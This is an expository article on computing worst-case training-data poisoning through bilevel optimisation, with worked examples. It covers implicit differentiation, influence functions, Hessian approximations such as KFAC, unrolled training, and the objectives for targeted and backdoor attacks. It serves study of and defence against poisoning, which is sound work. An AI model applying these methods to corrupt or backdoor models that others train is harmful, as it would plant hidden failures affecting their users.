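# Gradient-based search for worst-case training-data poisoning

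## What is a worst-case edit to a training set?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted software that generates signatures for computer worms, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Attackers have many opportunities because developers collect much of their training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*.

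A worst-case edit to a training set is the change, among all those a stated limit allows, that moves the trained model furthest toward the attacker's goal. Finding it is an optimisation problem. Cruder poisoning, such as mislabelling examples at random or stamping one pattern on a batch of images, requires no computation. Images and many other kinds of data are already lists of numbers, so an attacker can search for the worst-case edit with gradients, adjusting the data much as training adjusts the model.

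### Training as a function of the data

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $w$. In supervised learning each training example pairs an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell(w; x_i, y_i)$ measures how far the model's output on $x_i$ lies from $y_i$. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step SGD draws a small batch $B_t$ of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

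$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_w\,\ell(w_t; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Now fix the model's architecture, its starting parameters, the order of the batches and the step size. The final parameters then depend on nothing but the data, and a change to one example shifts them.

How far can one example shift them? Take a learner with a single parameter, which predicts $wx$ and trains on squared error. Its training set has a hundred examples, each with $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and with $y = x$, so training returns $w = 1$ and makes no errors. An attacker adds one example with input $x$ and label $-10$. Setting the derivative of the new training loss to zero gives

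$$w(x) = \frac{100 - 10x}{100 + x^2}.$$

At $x = 10$ the slope is zero, so one of the 101 examples has cancelled the effect of the other 100. The victim (whoever trains on the edited data) has followed the normal procedure.

### Edits and budgets

An attacker can add, remove, replace or relabel training examples, perturb their inputs, or change their weight in the training loss. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort edits by whether they change the label alone, the input alone, or the whole example, which includes examples the attacker made up. Edits that leave labels intact are called clean-label poisoning, and they suit cases where someone else does the labelling. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures or other outside tools determine its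 label.

A single training loss covers all of these edits:

$$L(w, z) = \frac{1}{\sum_i u_i}\sum_i u_i\,\ell(w;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i').$$

Here $z$ collects the perturbations $\delta_i$, the labels $y_i'$ and the weights $u_i$. The clean training set has $\delta_i = 0$, $y_i' = y_i$ and $u_i = 1$. Setting a weight to zero removes an example, and raising an empty slot's weight from zero to one adds one. The same equations, with a different objective, can be used to repair a training set. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, describe how a small trusted validation set can determine the importance of each example, so that training discounts corrupted data.

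Without a budget the question would be trivial, since an attacker who may swap the whole dataset can teach the model anything. Budgets come in several forms:

- A share of examples. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, class up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison and up to 30% as a medium one.
- A size for each change. The condition $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, for instance, lets every pixel of an image move by at most $\epsilon$.
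- A total over the whole set. In an example from *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker can reach every point of a regression dataset but may perturb the response values only within one overall allowance.

A "small" edit can therefore mean one that changes few examples or one that changes each example only slightly. An attacker who rewrites 1% of the examples at will needs very different access from one who changes every example imperceptibly. Cinà and colleagues consider the second kind of access a very demanding assumption, because an outsider can rarely alter a large part of a dataset that a victim gathers from many sources. Any claim that a small edit broke a model should state both the fraction of examples changed and how much each one changed.

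### The attacker's goals

The attacker's objective $F(w)$ scores the trained parameters $w$, and lower is better for the attacker. Three losses are used to define it. $\ell_V$ is the average loss on clean validation examples with correct labels, $\ell_T$ is the loss on chosen target inputs with the labels the attacker wants them to receive, and $\ell_{T+\tau}$ is the same loss on inputs that carry a pattern $\tau$.

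| Attack | Aim | Objective $F(w)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Lower accuracy on ordinary test data | $-\ell_V(w)$ |
| Targeted | Change the output on particular inputs | $\ell_V(w) + \ell_T(w)$ |
| Backdoor | Cause errors only when the trigger $\tau$ is present | $\ell_V(w) + \ell_{T+\tau}(w)$ |
| Model-targeted | Make training return chosen parameters $w^\dagger$ | $\lVert w - w^\dagger\rVert^2$ |

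Cinà and colleagues illustrate the first three with a classifier of street signs. An indiscriminate attack shifts the boundary between stop signs and speed limit signs so that the classifier fails on stop signs in general. A targeted attack bends the boundary around one stop sign and leaves the rest unchanged. A backdoor attack makes the classifier label any stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign, while it still labels clean signs correctly.

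The term $\ell_V$ in the targeted and backdoor objectives is meant to conceal the attack by preserving the model's overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a victim who checks standard performance figures will usually notice an indiscriminate attack. A model that errs on one image in ten thousand passes the same check. Some formulations drop the term and rely on a small budget to keep overall accuracy intact. Other attacks target a whole subpopulation of inputs, which puts them between indiscriminate and targeted attacks.

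In a model-targeted attack, the attacker first decides what harm to cause by picking a corrupted model $w^\dagger$, then looks for data that lead training to it. This differs from "model poisoning" in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, where the attacker controls the parameters directly.

An adversarial example is a test input that an attacker has altered to make a trained model err, without changing the model's parameters. Editing the training set changes the parameters the model learns, so it can affect inputs that the attacker never touches.

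### What the attacker knows and controls

Worst-case analysis assumes a powerful attacker. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the clean training data, the model's architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size). Vassilev and colleagues concede that these assumptions are very strong, but justify them as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet. Black-box attackers know almost nothing about the system, though they may be able to send it queries. Gray-box attackers fall between the two, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model but not its training data.

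An attacker without full knowledge can train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim's, and compute the edit against it. How well the edit works then depends on how closely the two models match. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning attacks use this method. They also point out that earlier work had not stated whether it assumed the attacker knows the test inputs in advance. This matters because an edit tuned to one photograph of a sign may not work on another photograph of the same sign.

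The attacker controls much less than they know. They edit the data within the budget before training begins, but do not change the training code, the random seed or the resulting parameters. Backdoor attacks also require someone to put the trigger into an input at test time. The victim may train from scratch or fine-tune an existing model on the edited data. If the victim hands training over to the attacker entirely, the problem is different because the attacker no longer has to anticipate the victim's training procedure.

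### The bilevel problem

With these pieces the search for a worst-case edit takes one line:

$$\min_{z \in Z}\; F(w(z)) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad w(z) \in \arg\min_{w}\, L(w, z).$$

The edit is $z$, and $Z$ is the set of edits that the budget allows. $L(w,z)$ is the training loss on the edited data, $\arg\min_w L(w,z)$ is the set of parameters that minimise it, and $w(z)$ is the result that training returns. $F$ is the attacker's score for that result. The minimisation on the left is the outer problem, in which the attacker chooses an edit, and the constraint on the right is the inner problem, in which the victim trains the model. The problem is called bilevel because one optimisation problem is inside another. Goldblum and colleagues say that data poisoning in general has this form, and that methods that avoid solving it directly are heuristics for it.

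The attacker can change $w$ only indirectly, through the training data, and the training procedure works against the attack. Cinà and colleagues note that in indiscriminate attacks, the inner problem minimises error while the outer problem maximises it, both on data from the same distribution.

Economists call this structure a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. A leader moves first, anticipating that a follower will see the move and make the best reply. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats the attacker as the leader and the victim's training as the follower's reply, although the victim is unaware of the attacker and trains as usual. Related work reverses the order. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026), the learner leads by committing to a predictor, anticipating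 how a data provider will alter the inputs in response.

If several parameter settings minimise the training loss equally well, $w(z)$ is not a single point, and the attacker's score depends on which setting the victim reaches. The optimistic convention picks the minimiser that is best for the attacker, and the pessimistic convention picks the one that is worst. Many convex learners, including regularised logistic regression, avoid this ambiguity because they have a unique minimiser. With neural networks, SGD stops at a point that depends on the starting parameters and the order of the batches, usually short of an exact minimum. $w(z)$ can then only mean the parameters that a particular training run returned, and an attacker who cannot see the random seed has to plan for a range of possible results.

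### Why the problem is hard

The most immediate obstacle is the amount of computation, because scoring one candidate edit exactly requires training a model on the edited data. CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 small training images, each made up of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each). An attacker who can edit 1% of the images therefore has about 1.5 million numbers to choose. Nudging each in turn to see whether it helps would take about 1.5 million training runs for a single step of the search.

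Even if training took little compute, the search would still be difficult, because the outer problem can have several local maxima even when the inner one is smooth and convex. The one-parameter learner shows this, even though it has an exact formula for the trained model. Suppose the attacker can place the extra example anywhere between $x = -30$ and $x = 30$ and wants to raise the mean squared error on the clean data, which equals $(w(x) - 1)^2$. The worst-case edit is $x \approx 24.1$, which changes the slope to $-0.21$ and raises the error from 0 to 1.46. A gradient search that starts above zero finds it. A search that starts between $-10$ and 0 stops at a local maximum at $x \approx -4.1$, with an error of 0.04, and one that starts below $-10$ stops at another at the edge of the budget, $x = -30$, with an error of 0.36.

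Results in complexity theory suggest that no general method will avoid such traps. Mehra and Hamm cite a 1991 proof by Bard that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one is quadratic. NP-hard means that a fast algorithm for every instance would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) shows that the problem stays hard when both levels are linear and the leader controls only a single number between 0 and 1. In the proof, the follower's problem converts the base-3 digits of that number into a long list of true-or-false values, so choosing the number well amounts to solving a logic puzzle of any size. Tightly limiting the attacker's choices therefore doesn't guarantee an easy search. Fixing the number of inner variables does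 make the linear problem tractable, but in a trained model those variables are the parameters, and there are many of them.

These theorems cover whole families of problems, so they apply to poisoning less directly than they may seem to. The follower in Sugishita and Carvalho's proof optimises under linear constraints, which ordinary training lacks. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, show that removing the constraints does not help in general, because smooth unconstrained bilevel problems can be as hard as minimising discontinuous functions. They conclude that bilevel problems are manageable only if the inner problem has some regularity. Convex learners such as logistic regression have much of this regularity, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) accordingly applies global optimisation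 to the bilevel problem for that model. The hardness result closest to poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues report from work by Xiao and others, is that finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard. Xiao and others used heuristics for that reason.

Attackers who use gradients search for a good local optimum, with no guarantee of finding the global one. They follow the hypergradient, which is the derivative of $F(w(z))$ with respect to $z$, taken through the training process.

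## How does gradient descent search over training sets?

To run gradient descent on a training set, the attacker trains a model, works out how the model's score would change if each part of the data changed slightly, and shifts the data in the direction that improves the score. The attacker then discards the model and repeats these steps on the changed data.

### The outer loop

Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, analyse a simple version of this search for bilevel problems in general. For a poisoning attack, with $z_s$ as the edit after $s$ rounds, it runs as follows:

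1. Pick the training examples to edit and start from their clean values, or from a crude edit such as a flipped label.
2. Train a model on the edited data with SGD to get an approximation of $w(z_s)$.
3. Draw a minibatch of held-out examples, which are not in the training set, and compute the gradient of the attacker's objective $F$ with respect to the parameters.
4. Convert that gradient into an estimate $\hat g_s$ of the hypergradient.
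5. Move the data a short way against $\hat g_s$.
6. If the result breaks the budget, replace it with the nearest edit that the budget allows.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop when the score no longer improves or the compute runs out.

Steps 5 and 6 together are

$$z_{s+1} = P_Z\left(z_s - \alpha\,\hat g_s\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the outer step size and $P_Z$ is projection, the map that sends a point to the nearest member of the allowed set $Z$. If the budget lets each pixel move by at most $\epsilon$, projection clips every pixel change to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. If it limits the overall length of the change to an image, projection shrinks any change that is too long. A limit on the number of edited examples doesn't fit this scheme so well, because the edits that satisfy it do not form a convex set. Attackers usually get around this by choosing which examples to edit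 before the search starts.

The loop takes far less computation than nudging each pixel value in turn, because it gets every derivative from one training run and the extra work in step 4.

The loop randomly draws the SGD batches in step 2, the held-out minibatch in step 3, any minibatches in step 4, and often the starting parameters and the examples to edit. The update and projection are deterministic given the estimate. Because of the randomness, two runs of the same search can end at different edits, and a lucky held-out minibatch can make an edit look more damaging than it is. To measure the damage, the attacker has to train a fresh model on the final dataset and test it on examples not used in the search.

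A regression with three data points shows the loop at work. The victim fits a line through the origin, with slope $w$, to the points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,y)$, and the attacker controls only the label $y$. The victim minimises

$$L(w,y) = \tfrac12\left[(w-1)^2 + (2w-2)^2 + (w-y)^2\right],$$

which gives $w = (5+y)/6$. The attacker wants a flat line, so the outer objective is $F = w^2/2$. Since $w$ changes by $1/6$ for each unit of $y$, the hypergradient is $dF/dy = w/6$.

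The search starts at $y = 1$, where the slope $w$ is $1$ and the hypergradient is $1/6$. A step size of 18 moves the label down by 3, to $-2$, and retraining gives $w = 0.5$. The hypergradient is now $1/12$, so the next step moves the label to $-3.5$, and retraining gives $w = 0.25$. Each round halves the slope, and the label approaches $-5$. A step size of 36 would have reached a flat line in one round, while any step size above 72 would overshoot $-5$ by more each round.

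Now suppose the budget forbids labels below $-1$. The first step still leads to $y = -2$, but projection returns the label to $-1$, where the slope is $2/3$. The hypergradient there is $1/9$, so each further step lowers the label and projection returns it to $-1$. In this case the stopping point is also the worst-case edit, because $F$ keeps falling as $y$ goes from $1$ to $-5$.

### Implicit differentiation

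The example has a formula for the trained model, which most learners lack. Implicit differentiation finds the derivative without one. When training has reached an optimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

$$\nabla_w L(w(z), z) = 0.$$

This stationarity condition is the simplest case of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe optima of problems that may also have constraints. It holds for every edit $z$, so when the data change a little, the parameters must move just enough to bring the gradient back to zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to $z$ gives

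$$H\,\frac{dw}{dz} + M = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{ww}L, \quad M = \nabla^2_{wz}L.$$

The Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss in the parameters, so it measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained model. The mixed derivative $M$ measures how much each data change would alter the training gradient if the parameters stayed put. Solving for $dw/dz$ and applying the chain rule to $F$ gives the hypergradient:

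$$\frac{dw}{dz} = -H^{-1}M, \qquad \nabla_z F(w(z)) = -M^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla F(w).$$

In the three-point regression, $H = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6$ and $M = -1$, so $dw/dy = -(1/6)(-1) = 1/6$, which matches the formula.

The order of multiplication greatly affects the amount of computation required. Computing $dw/dz$ explicitly means solving a linear system for every number the attacker controls. The attacker can instead solve the single system $Hv = \nabla F(w)$ and then compute $-M^\top v$, which gives the gradient of $F$ with respect to all of those numbers.

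The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, that $H$ has an inverse, and that the victim trains to an optimum. Regularised logistic regression meets all three conditions, because its loss is smooth and the penalty on large parameters makes it curve upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually don't meet them, often because their parameters can move in some directions without changing the training loss, which leaves $H$ without an inverse. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) note in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* that training in practice stops short of the optimum, and the formula evaluated there is an approximation.

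Even when all the assumptions hold, the hypergradient is accurate only for small changes to the training data. After a large step, the attacker has to retrain the model to measure the effect.

### Attacks on convex learners

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used implicit differentiation to place a single poison point. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible, with a penalty for each point that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. Points beyond the margin on the correct side have no effect on the boundary. Each point exactly on the margin satisfies an equation, and Biggio and colleagues differentiated these equations with respect to the poison point's position. The result is a linear system small enough to solve exactly, with one unknown for each point on the margin and one for the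 boundary's offset.

The SVM's penalty, the hinge loss, has a kink at the edge of the margin, so the derivative is valid only while every training point stays in its group (outside the margin, on it, or past it). Biggio and colleagues had no fast way to find the largest step that would keep the groups intact, so they took small fixed steps and updated the SVM solution after each one. They maximised the hinge loss on 500 held-out examples rather than the number of errors, because an error count stays constant until some example crosses the decision boundary, which makes its gradient zero almost everywhere.

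The experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with three pairs of digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0) and 100 training images for each pair. Each search started with an image of one digit labelled as the other. When the poison was only this mislabelled image, the SVM misclassified 2–5% of digits. By the end of the search, it misclassified 15–20%. People can recognise the changes in the poison images. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it resembled a 1.

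One poison among 101 examples is about 1% of the training set, but the result is weak evidence about larger datasets. With only 100 other images and 784 pixel values per image, a single point has unusual influence. The 15–20% figure also comes from individual runs that Biggio and colleagues chose as illustrations. When they repeated the attack on random training sets, error rose steadily as they added poisons but varied widely between runs. For a linear SVM, the damage can keep growing as the poison moves away from the rest of the data, so they had to limit its position.

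Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the approach to a broad family of convex learners. They replaced the victim's training problem with its KKT conditions, which turns two nested problems into one problem with equations as constraints, and then used the implicit derivative to take projected gradient steps. In their SVM and logistic-regression attacks, the attacker tries to make the trained parameters match a chosen target, with a penalty on the total squared change to the data. This penalty, which they call effort, replaces a fixed budget.

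In one experiment, the attacker tried to make an SVM treat alcohol content as the only feature that predicts wine quality. The dataset had 1,600 wines with 11 features each. The search reached the target parameters with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack that moved each wine just far enough to fit the target model without any loss. In another experiment, the attacker wanted a logistic-regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The search needed an effort of 232 on 4,601 emails, compared with 390 for deleting the word's frequency from every email.

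The search reduced the effort needed, but the edits were still not small. By Mei and Zhu's definition, an effort of 370 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.65 standard deviations in every feature of every wine, and the search concentrated most of that change on alcohol. The experiments show that gradients can find a way to reach a chosen model with less effort when the attacker can rewrite the inputs of the entire dataset, but they don't show what an attacker could do with access to 1% of it.

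Mei and Zhu also showed that the form of the best attack depends on how the attacker measures effort. They found exact solutions for ordinary linear regression when the attacker changes only the labels. The best attack spreads small changes over many labels if effort is the sum of squared changes, but alters only one label if effort is the sum of absolute changes.

The three-point regression shows the difference when the attacker starts from $y = 1$, can change any of the labels, and again aims for a flat line. The attacker minimizes squared effort by subtracting 1, 2 and 1 from the three labels, which sets them all to zero. To minimize absolute effort, the attacker subtracts 3 from the label at $x = 2$. That point has twice the influence of the others, so changing the label at $x = 1$ alone would take a change of 6.

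Kinks are harder to handle when the learner penalises the sum of the absolute values of its parameters, a common way to keep a regression model simple. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* smooths the kinks and adds a small quadratic term so that the regularised problem has a unique solution, then shrinks both changes as the search goes on. The derivative can still jump, so the algorithm computes it at several nearby points and looks for a step that works for all of them. In a test with 100 training examples and 50 features, the attack raised a regression model's validation error from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the variant, while the best of 2,000 random edits raised it to 11.3. Using 5 nearby points worked as well as using 101 and took about 3 seconds instead of 34.

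The paper describes the allowed change as about 3% of the size of the labels. This appears to be a measure of squared length, because the stated budget is 1–5% of the labels' average squared length. Measured by plain length, the change is larger, at 10–22%. The attack is still much stronger than random search.

### Influence functions

The same derivative can score examples that the attacker has not altered. Suppose the victim gives training example $i$ slightly more weight $u_i$ in the average loss over $n$ examples. Implicit differentiation then gives

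$$\frac{dF}{du_i} = -\frac1n\,\nabla F(w)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Statisticians call this kind of quantity an influence function. Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so reversing the sign of its influence estimates the effect of removal. An attacker can rank a whole training set this way with a single linear solve, plus one gradient per example.

The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation. In the three-point regression with $y = -2$, the slope is 0.5, and the influence formula predicts that removing the third point would raise it to about 0.92. Retraining without the point gives exactly 1. The prediction is too low because the formula keeps the Hessian fixed at 6, while removing the point lowers it to 5. Such errors can grow when many examples change together.

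Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to modern image classifiers and used it for a targeted attack. The classifier they attacked distinguished dogs from fish, using a logistic regression trained on features from a pretrained neural network whose parameters stayed fixed. For one test image at a time, they searched for imperceptible changes to training images that would reverse the classifier's prediction, retraining it after each step of the search.

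The clean model classified 591 test images correctly. For 57% of them, changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the model's answer. Changing two was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one. These edits changed far fewer examples than Mei and Zhu's, and changed each one much less, but the goal was also much narrower, since each edit had to reverse only one answer. The inner problem was also convex, because the victim trained only the last layer. The experiment shows that imperceptible pixel changes can shift features enough to change a logistic regression's predictions, but not that they would still work if the victim trained the whole network.

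### What theory guarantees

With minibatches, the trained model and the solution of the linear system are both approximate, and the held-out gradient is estimated from a sample. Grazzi and colleagues proved that the search still converges if each training step is a contraction on average, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two parameter settings by at most a fixed factor $q < 1$. In the three-point regression, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance between two slopes by $|1 - 6\eta|$, so it is a contraction for any $\eta$ between 0 and $1/3$. More generally, gradient descent with a small enough step is a contraction when the training loss is smooth and curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction (strong convexity).

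Since a search can stop at the edge of the budget with a nonzero hypergradient, the theorem measures progress by how far the next projected step would move. With $f(z) = F(w(z))$, this is

$$G_\alpha(z) = \frac1\alpha\left(z - P_Z(z - \alpha\nabla f(z))\right).$$

In the regression with the limit $y \ge -1$, the hypergradient at $y = -1$ is $1/9$ but $G_\alpha$ is zero, because projection cancels the whole step. Grazzi and colleagues let the number of training steps, the number of steps on the linear system and the minibatch size all grow in proportion to the round number. Under further smoothness and noise conditions, and with a small enough outer step, they showed that after $S$ rounds

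$$\frac1S\sum_{s=0}^{S-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|G_\alpha(z_s)\|^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{1 + \log S}{S}$$

for some constant $C$. Later rounds cost more, so the total number of samples grows as $S^2$. Bringing the average below $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate for methods that rely on noisy gradients of this kind. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore costs about four times as many samples.

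The theorem guarantees an edit that small changes cannot improve, but that edit may be far from the worst case, as it was for the one-parameter learner with three local maxima. The constants are also very large. In the basic version of the result, the bound on the number of samples grows with the sixteenth power of $1/(1-q)$, so doubling $1/(1-q)$ multiplies the bound by 65,536. Grazzi and colleagues say that theoretical settings for such methods are often too conservative to use, and they tuned their own experiments by random search.

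Grazzi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a linear classifier. The attacker could edit 9,000 of the 45,000 training images, chosen at random, to lower accuracy on 15,000 held-out images. The search therefore had about 7 million pixel values to adjust. It used minibatches of 90 images for training and for the linear system, but all the held-out images for the outer objective. Each algorithm could use up to 2 million gradient and second-derivative computations on single examples, and the researchers kept the best of 200 random settings for each.

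The method reduced test accuracy to 78.05%. Two competing methods, which reduced it to 78.01% and 76.78%, started each round from the previous round's trained model instead of training afresh. This shortcut, called a warm start, saves computation because the data change little between rounds. It causes no mismatch with the victim's model here, because the loss is strongly convex and training reaches the same optimum from any starting point.

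Methods that took only one training step per round did much worse. Two of them left accuracy above 90%, and a third, which computed each training step on the full dataset, reduced it to 83.03%. For a fixed amount of computation, training more in each round and making fewer changes to the data worked better.

Grazzi and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean data. In a separate experiment, Liao and colleagues measured 92.34% for a logistic regression on MNIST, which suggests that the attack lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. However, the attack had a large budget, since it could alter 20% of the training set and change each image by a distance of up to 5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 0.18 per pixel when spread evenly, which would be easy to see.

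### Approximating the inverse Hessian

For larger models, the main obstacle is solving the linear system $Hv = \nabla F(w)$. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which makes the matrix too large to store in practice, let alone invert. But software can compute the product of $H$ with any vector without forming $H$, using about as much computation as a gradient takes. Most methods for approximately solving the system use these products.

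The conjugate gradient method solves the system by finding the $v$ that minimises $\frac12 v^\top H v - \nabla F(w)^\top v$. Each iteration needs one product with $H$ and moves $v$ in a direction chosen to avoid undoing the progress of earlier iterations. The method works reliably only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and it slows down when the curvature is much greater in some directions than in others.

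Another option is the Neumann series, which replaces division by repeated multiplication:

$$H^{-1} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I - H)^k.$$

The series converges if the curvature in every direction lies between 0 and 2, which the attacker can arrange by rescaling a strongly convex loss. For the three-point regression, scaling $H = 6$ by 0.1 gives $1/6 = 0.1\,(1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + \dots)$, and the first three terms already give 0.156. The crudest approximation replaces $H$ with the identity matrix. In the regression this gives $dw/dy = 1$, which is six times too large, though a smaller step size would correct it. The error is more serious with many parameters, because data changes move a model furthest along directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, and the identity matrix treats every direction alike.

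Liao and colleagues use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), a method originally developed to speed up neural network training. KFAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two small matrices. One summarises the layer's inputs, and the other how the loss responds to its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 2 million between them. KFAC inverts each small matrix separately, after adding a small value to each diagonal entry so that the inverse exists.

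One experiment compared the approximations on a linear regression with 100 data points, where the exact inverse Hessian could be computed. With 10 parameters, ten iterations of conjugate gradient had a relative error of 0.06% and KFAC had 0.8%. With 500 parameters, conjugate gradient's error rose to 7.8%, a 50-term Neumann series reached 14%, and KFAC stayed at 0.8%. The comparison favours KFAC because its structure matches the Hessian exactly in linear regression, so its only error is sampling noise. In a deep network, the approximation itself also adds error.

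The poisoning experiments are a more relevant test. Liao and colleagues took an existing attack, from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, and replaced its Hessian-based solver with KFAC. They set a poison budget of 3% and retrained the victim model on the poisoned data. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs, with simple label flipping for comparison.

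| Victim and data | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | Hessian solver | KFAC | Search time, Hessian and KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 1.52 | 2.78 | 5.40 | 0.7 and 0.4 hours |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.02% | 0.05 | 1.48 | 3.99 | 7.3 and 3.2 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 0.17 | 2.04 | 3.44 | 21.5 and 6.2 hours |

The drops are modest, and the CIFAR-10 model was weak to begin with. Liao and colleagues infer from the smaller drops for the two networks that complex models are less vulnerable. That inference calls for caution, because changing only the solver raised the drop for the fully connected network from 1.48 to 3.99 points. The first figure therefore reflected the quality of the search at least as much as the network's robustness, and the same could be true of the second.

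Attacks that avoid the bilevel problem can outperform bilevel search, even when the search uses a better hypergradient. Liao and colleagues also created "unlearnable" images, whose imperceptible changes are meant to stop a model from learning anything useful from them. KFAC reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 92.36% to 42.33% in 3.8 hours, while conjugate gradient reduced it only to 78.23% in 11.5 hours. A method that avoids the bilevel problem reduced it to 32.71% in under half an hour.

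KFAC makes the linear system practical to solve, but the formula behind that system still assumes that training has reached an optimum. Unrolling does not need this assumption because it differentiates through the training steps.

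## What if the attacker differentiates through only a few training steps?

Unrolling treats each step of gradient descent as a formula that takes the current parameters and the data and returns new parameters. Training chains these formulas together, so if each step is smooth, the chain rule gives the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the data. Going back through a whole run takes a lot of memory and computation, so the early attacks on neural networks differentiated through only a few steps.

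### The chain rule through training

For gradient descent on the full dataset, one step is $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\nabla_w L(w_t, z)$. The edit $z$ affects the step directly, by changing the training gradient, and indirectly, because earlier steps have already shifted $w_t$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dw_{t+1}}{dz} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{dw_t}{dz} - \eta M_t,$$

where $H_t$ and $M_t$ are the Hessian and the mixed derivative at $w_t$. The last term is the direct effect. The factor $I - \eta H_t$ determines how much of the earlier shift survives the step. Where the loss curves steeply upwards, little of it does, because the step pulls the parameters back towards the minimum.

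Computing this forwards means carrying a matrix with one entry for every pair of a parameter and a data value. With a million parameters and 1.5 million pixel values, that is 1.5 trillion entries. The attacker can instead work backwards. Start with $a = \nabla F(w_T)$ and $g = 0$, then for each step from the last to the first compute

$$g \leftarrow g - \eta M_t^\top a, \qquad a \leftarrow (I - \eta H_t)\,a.$$

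When the backward pass ends, $g$ is the hypergradient. The vector $a$ measures how much the attacker's final score would change if the parameters had been slightly different at that point in training. Both lines need only matrix-vector products, so the backward pass takes a small multiple of the computation used for training.

The difficulty is memory. $H_t$ and $M_t$ depend on $w_t$, so the backward pass needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. Storing them all would take tens of terabytes for a network with a gigabyte of parameters trained for tens of thousands of steps. Checkpointing stores the parameters only at intervals and recomputes the steps in between. According to *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), this reduces the number of stored copies from $T$ to about $\sqrt T$ but doubles the computation.

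### Retracing the steps

*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) avoids most of the storage by running training in reverse. The method applies to SGD with momentum, which moves the parameters along a velocity that mixes the new gradient with a shrunken copy of the old velocity. In exact arithmetic, the parameters and velocity at each step determine those at the previous step, so the whole path can be recovered from the final ones. On a computer, shrinking the velocity discards its last digits, and the reversed run magnifies the resulting errors until it ends far from where training began. The method therefore stores only the lost digits, which cut memory use by a factor of 200 when each step kept 90% of the old velocity.

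"Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning" presents a method for tuning settings such as step sizes, but it also treats training data as a setting. It starts with ten blank images, one for each digit, and uses the derivative of the trained model's loss with respect to their pixels to adjust them until a model trained on them does well on MNIST. A poisoner can use the same derivative to make the model worse.

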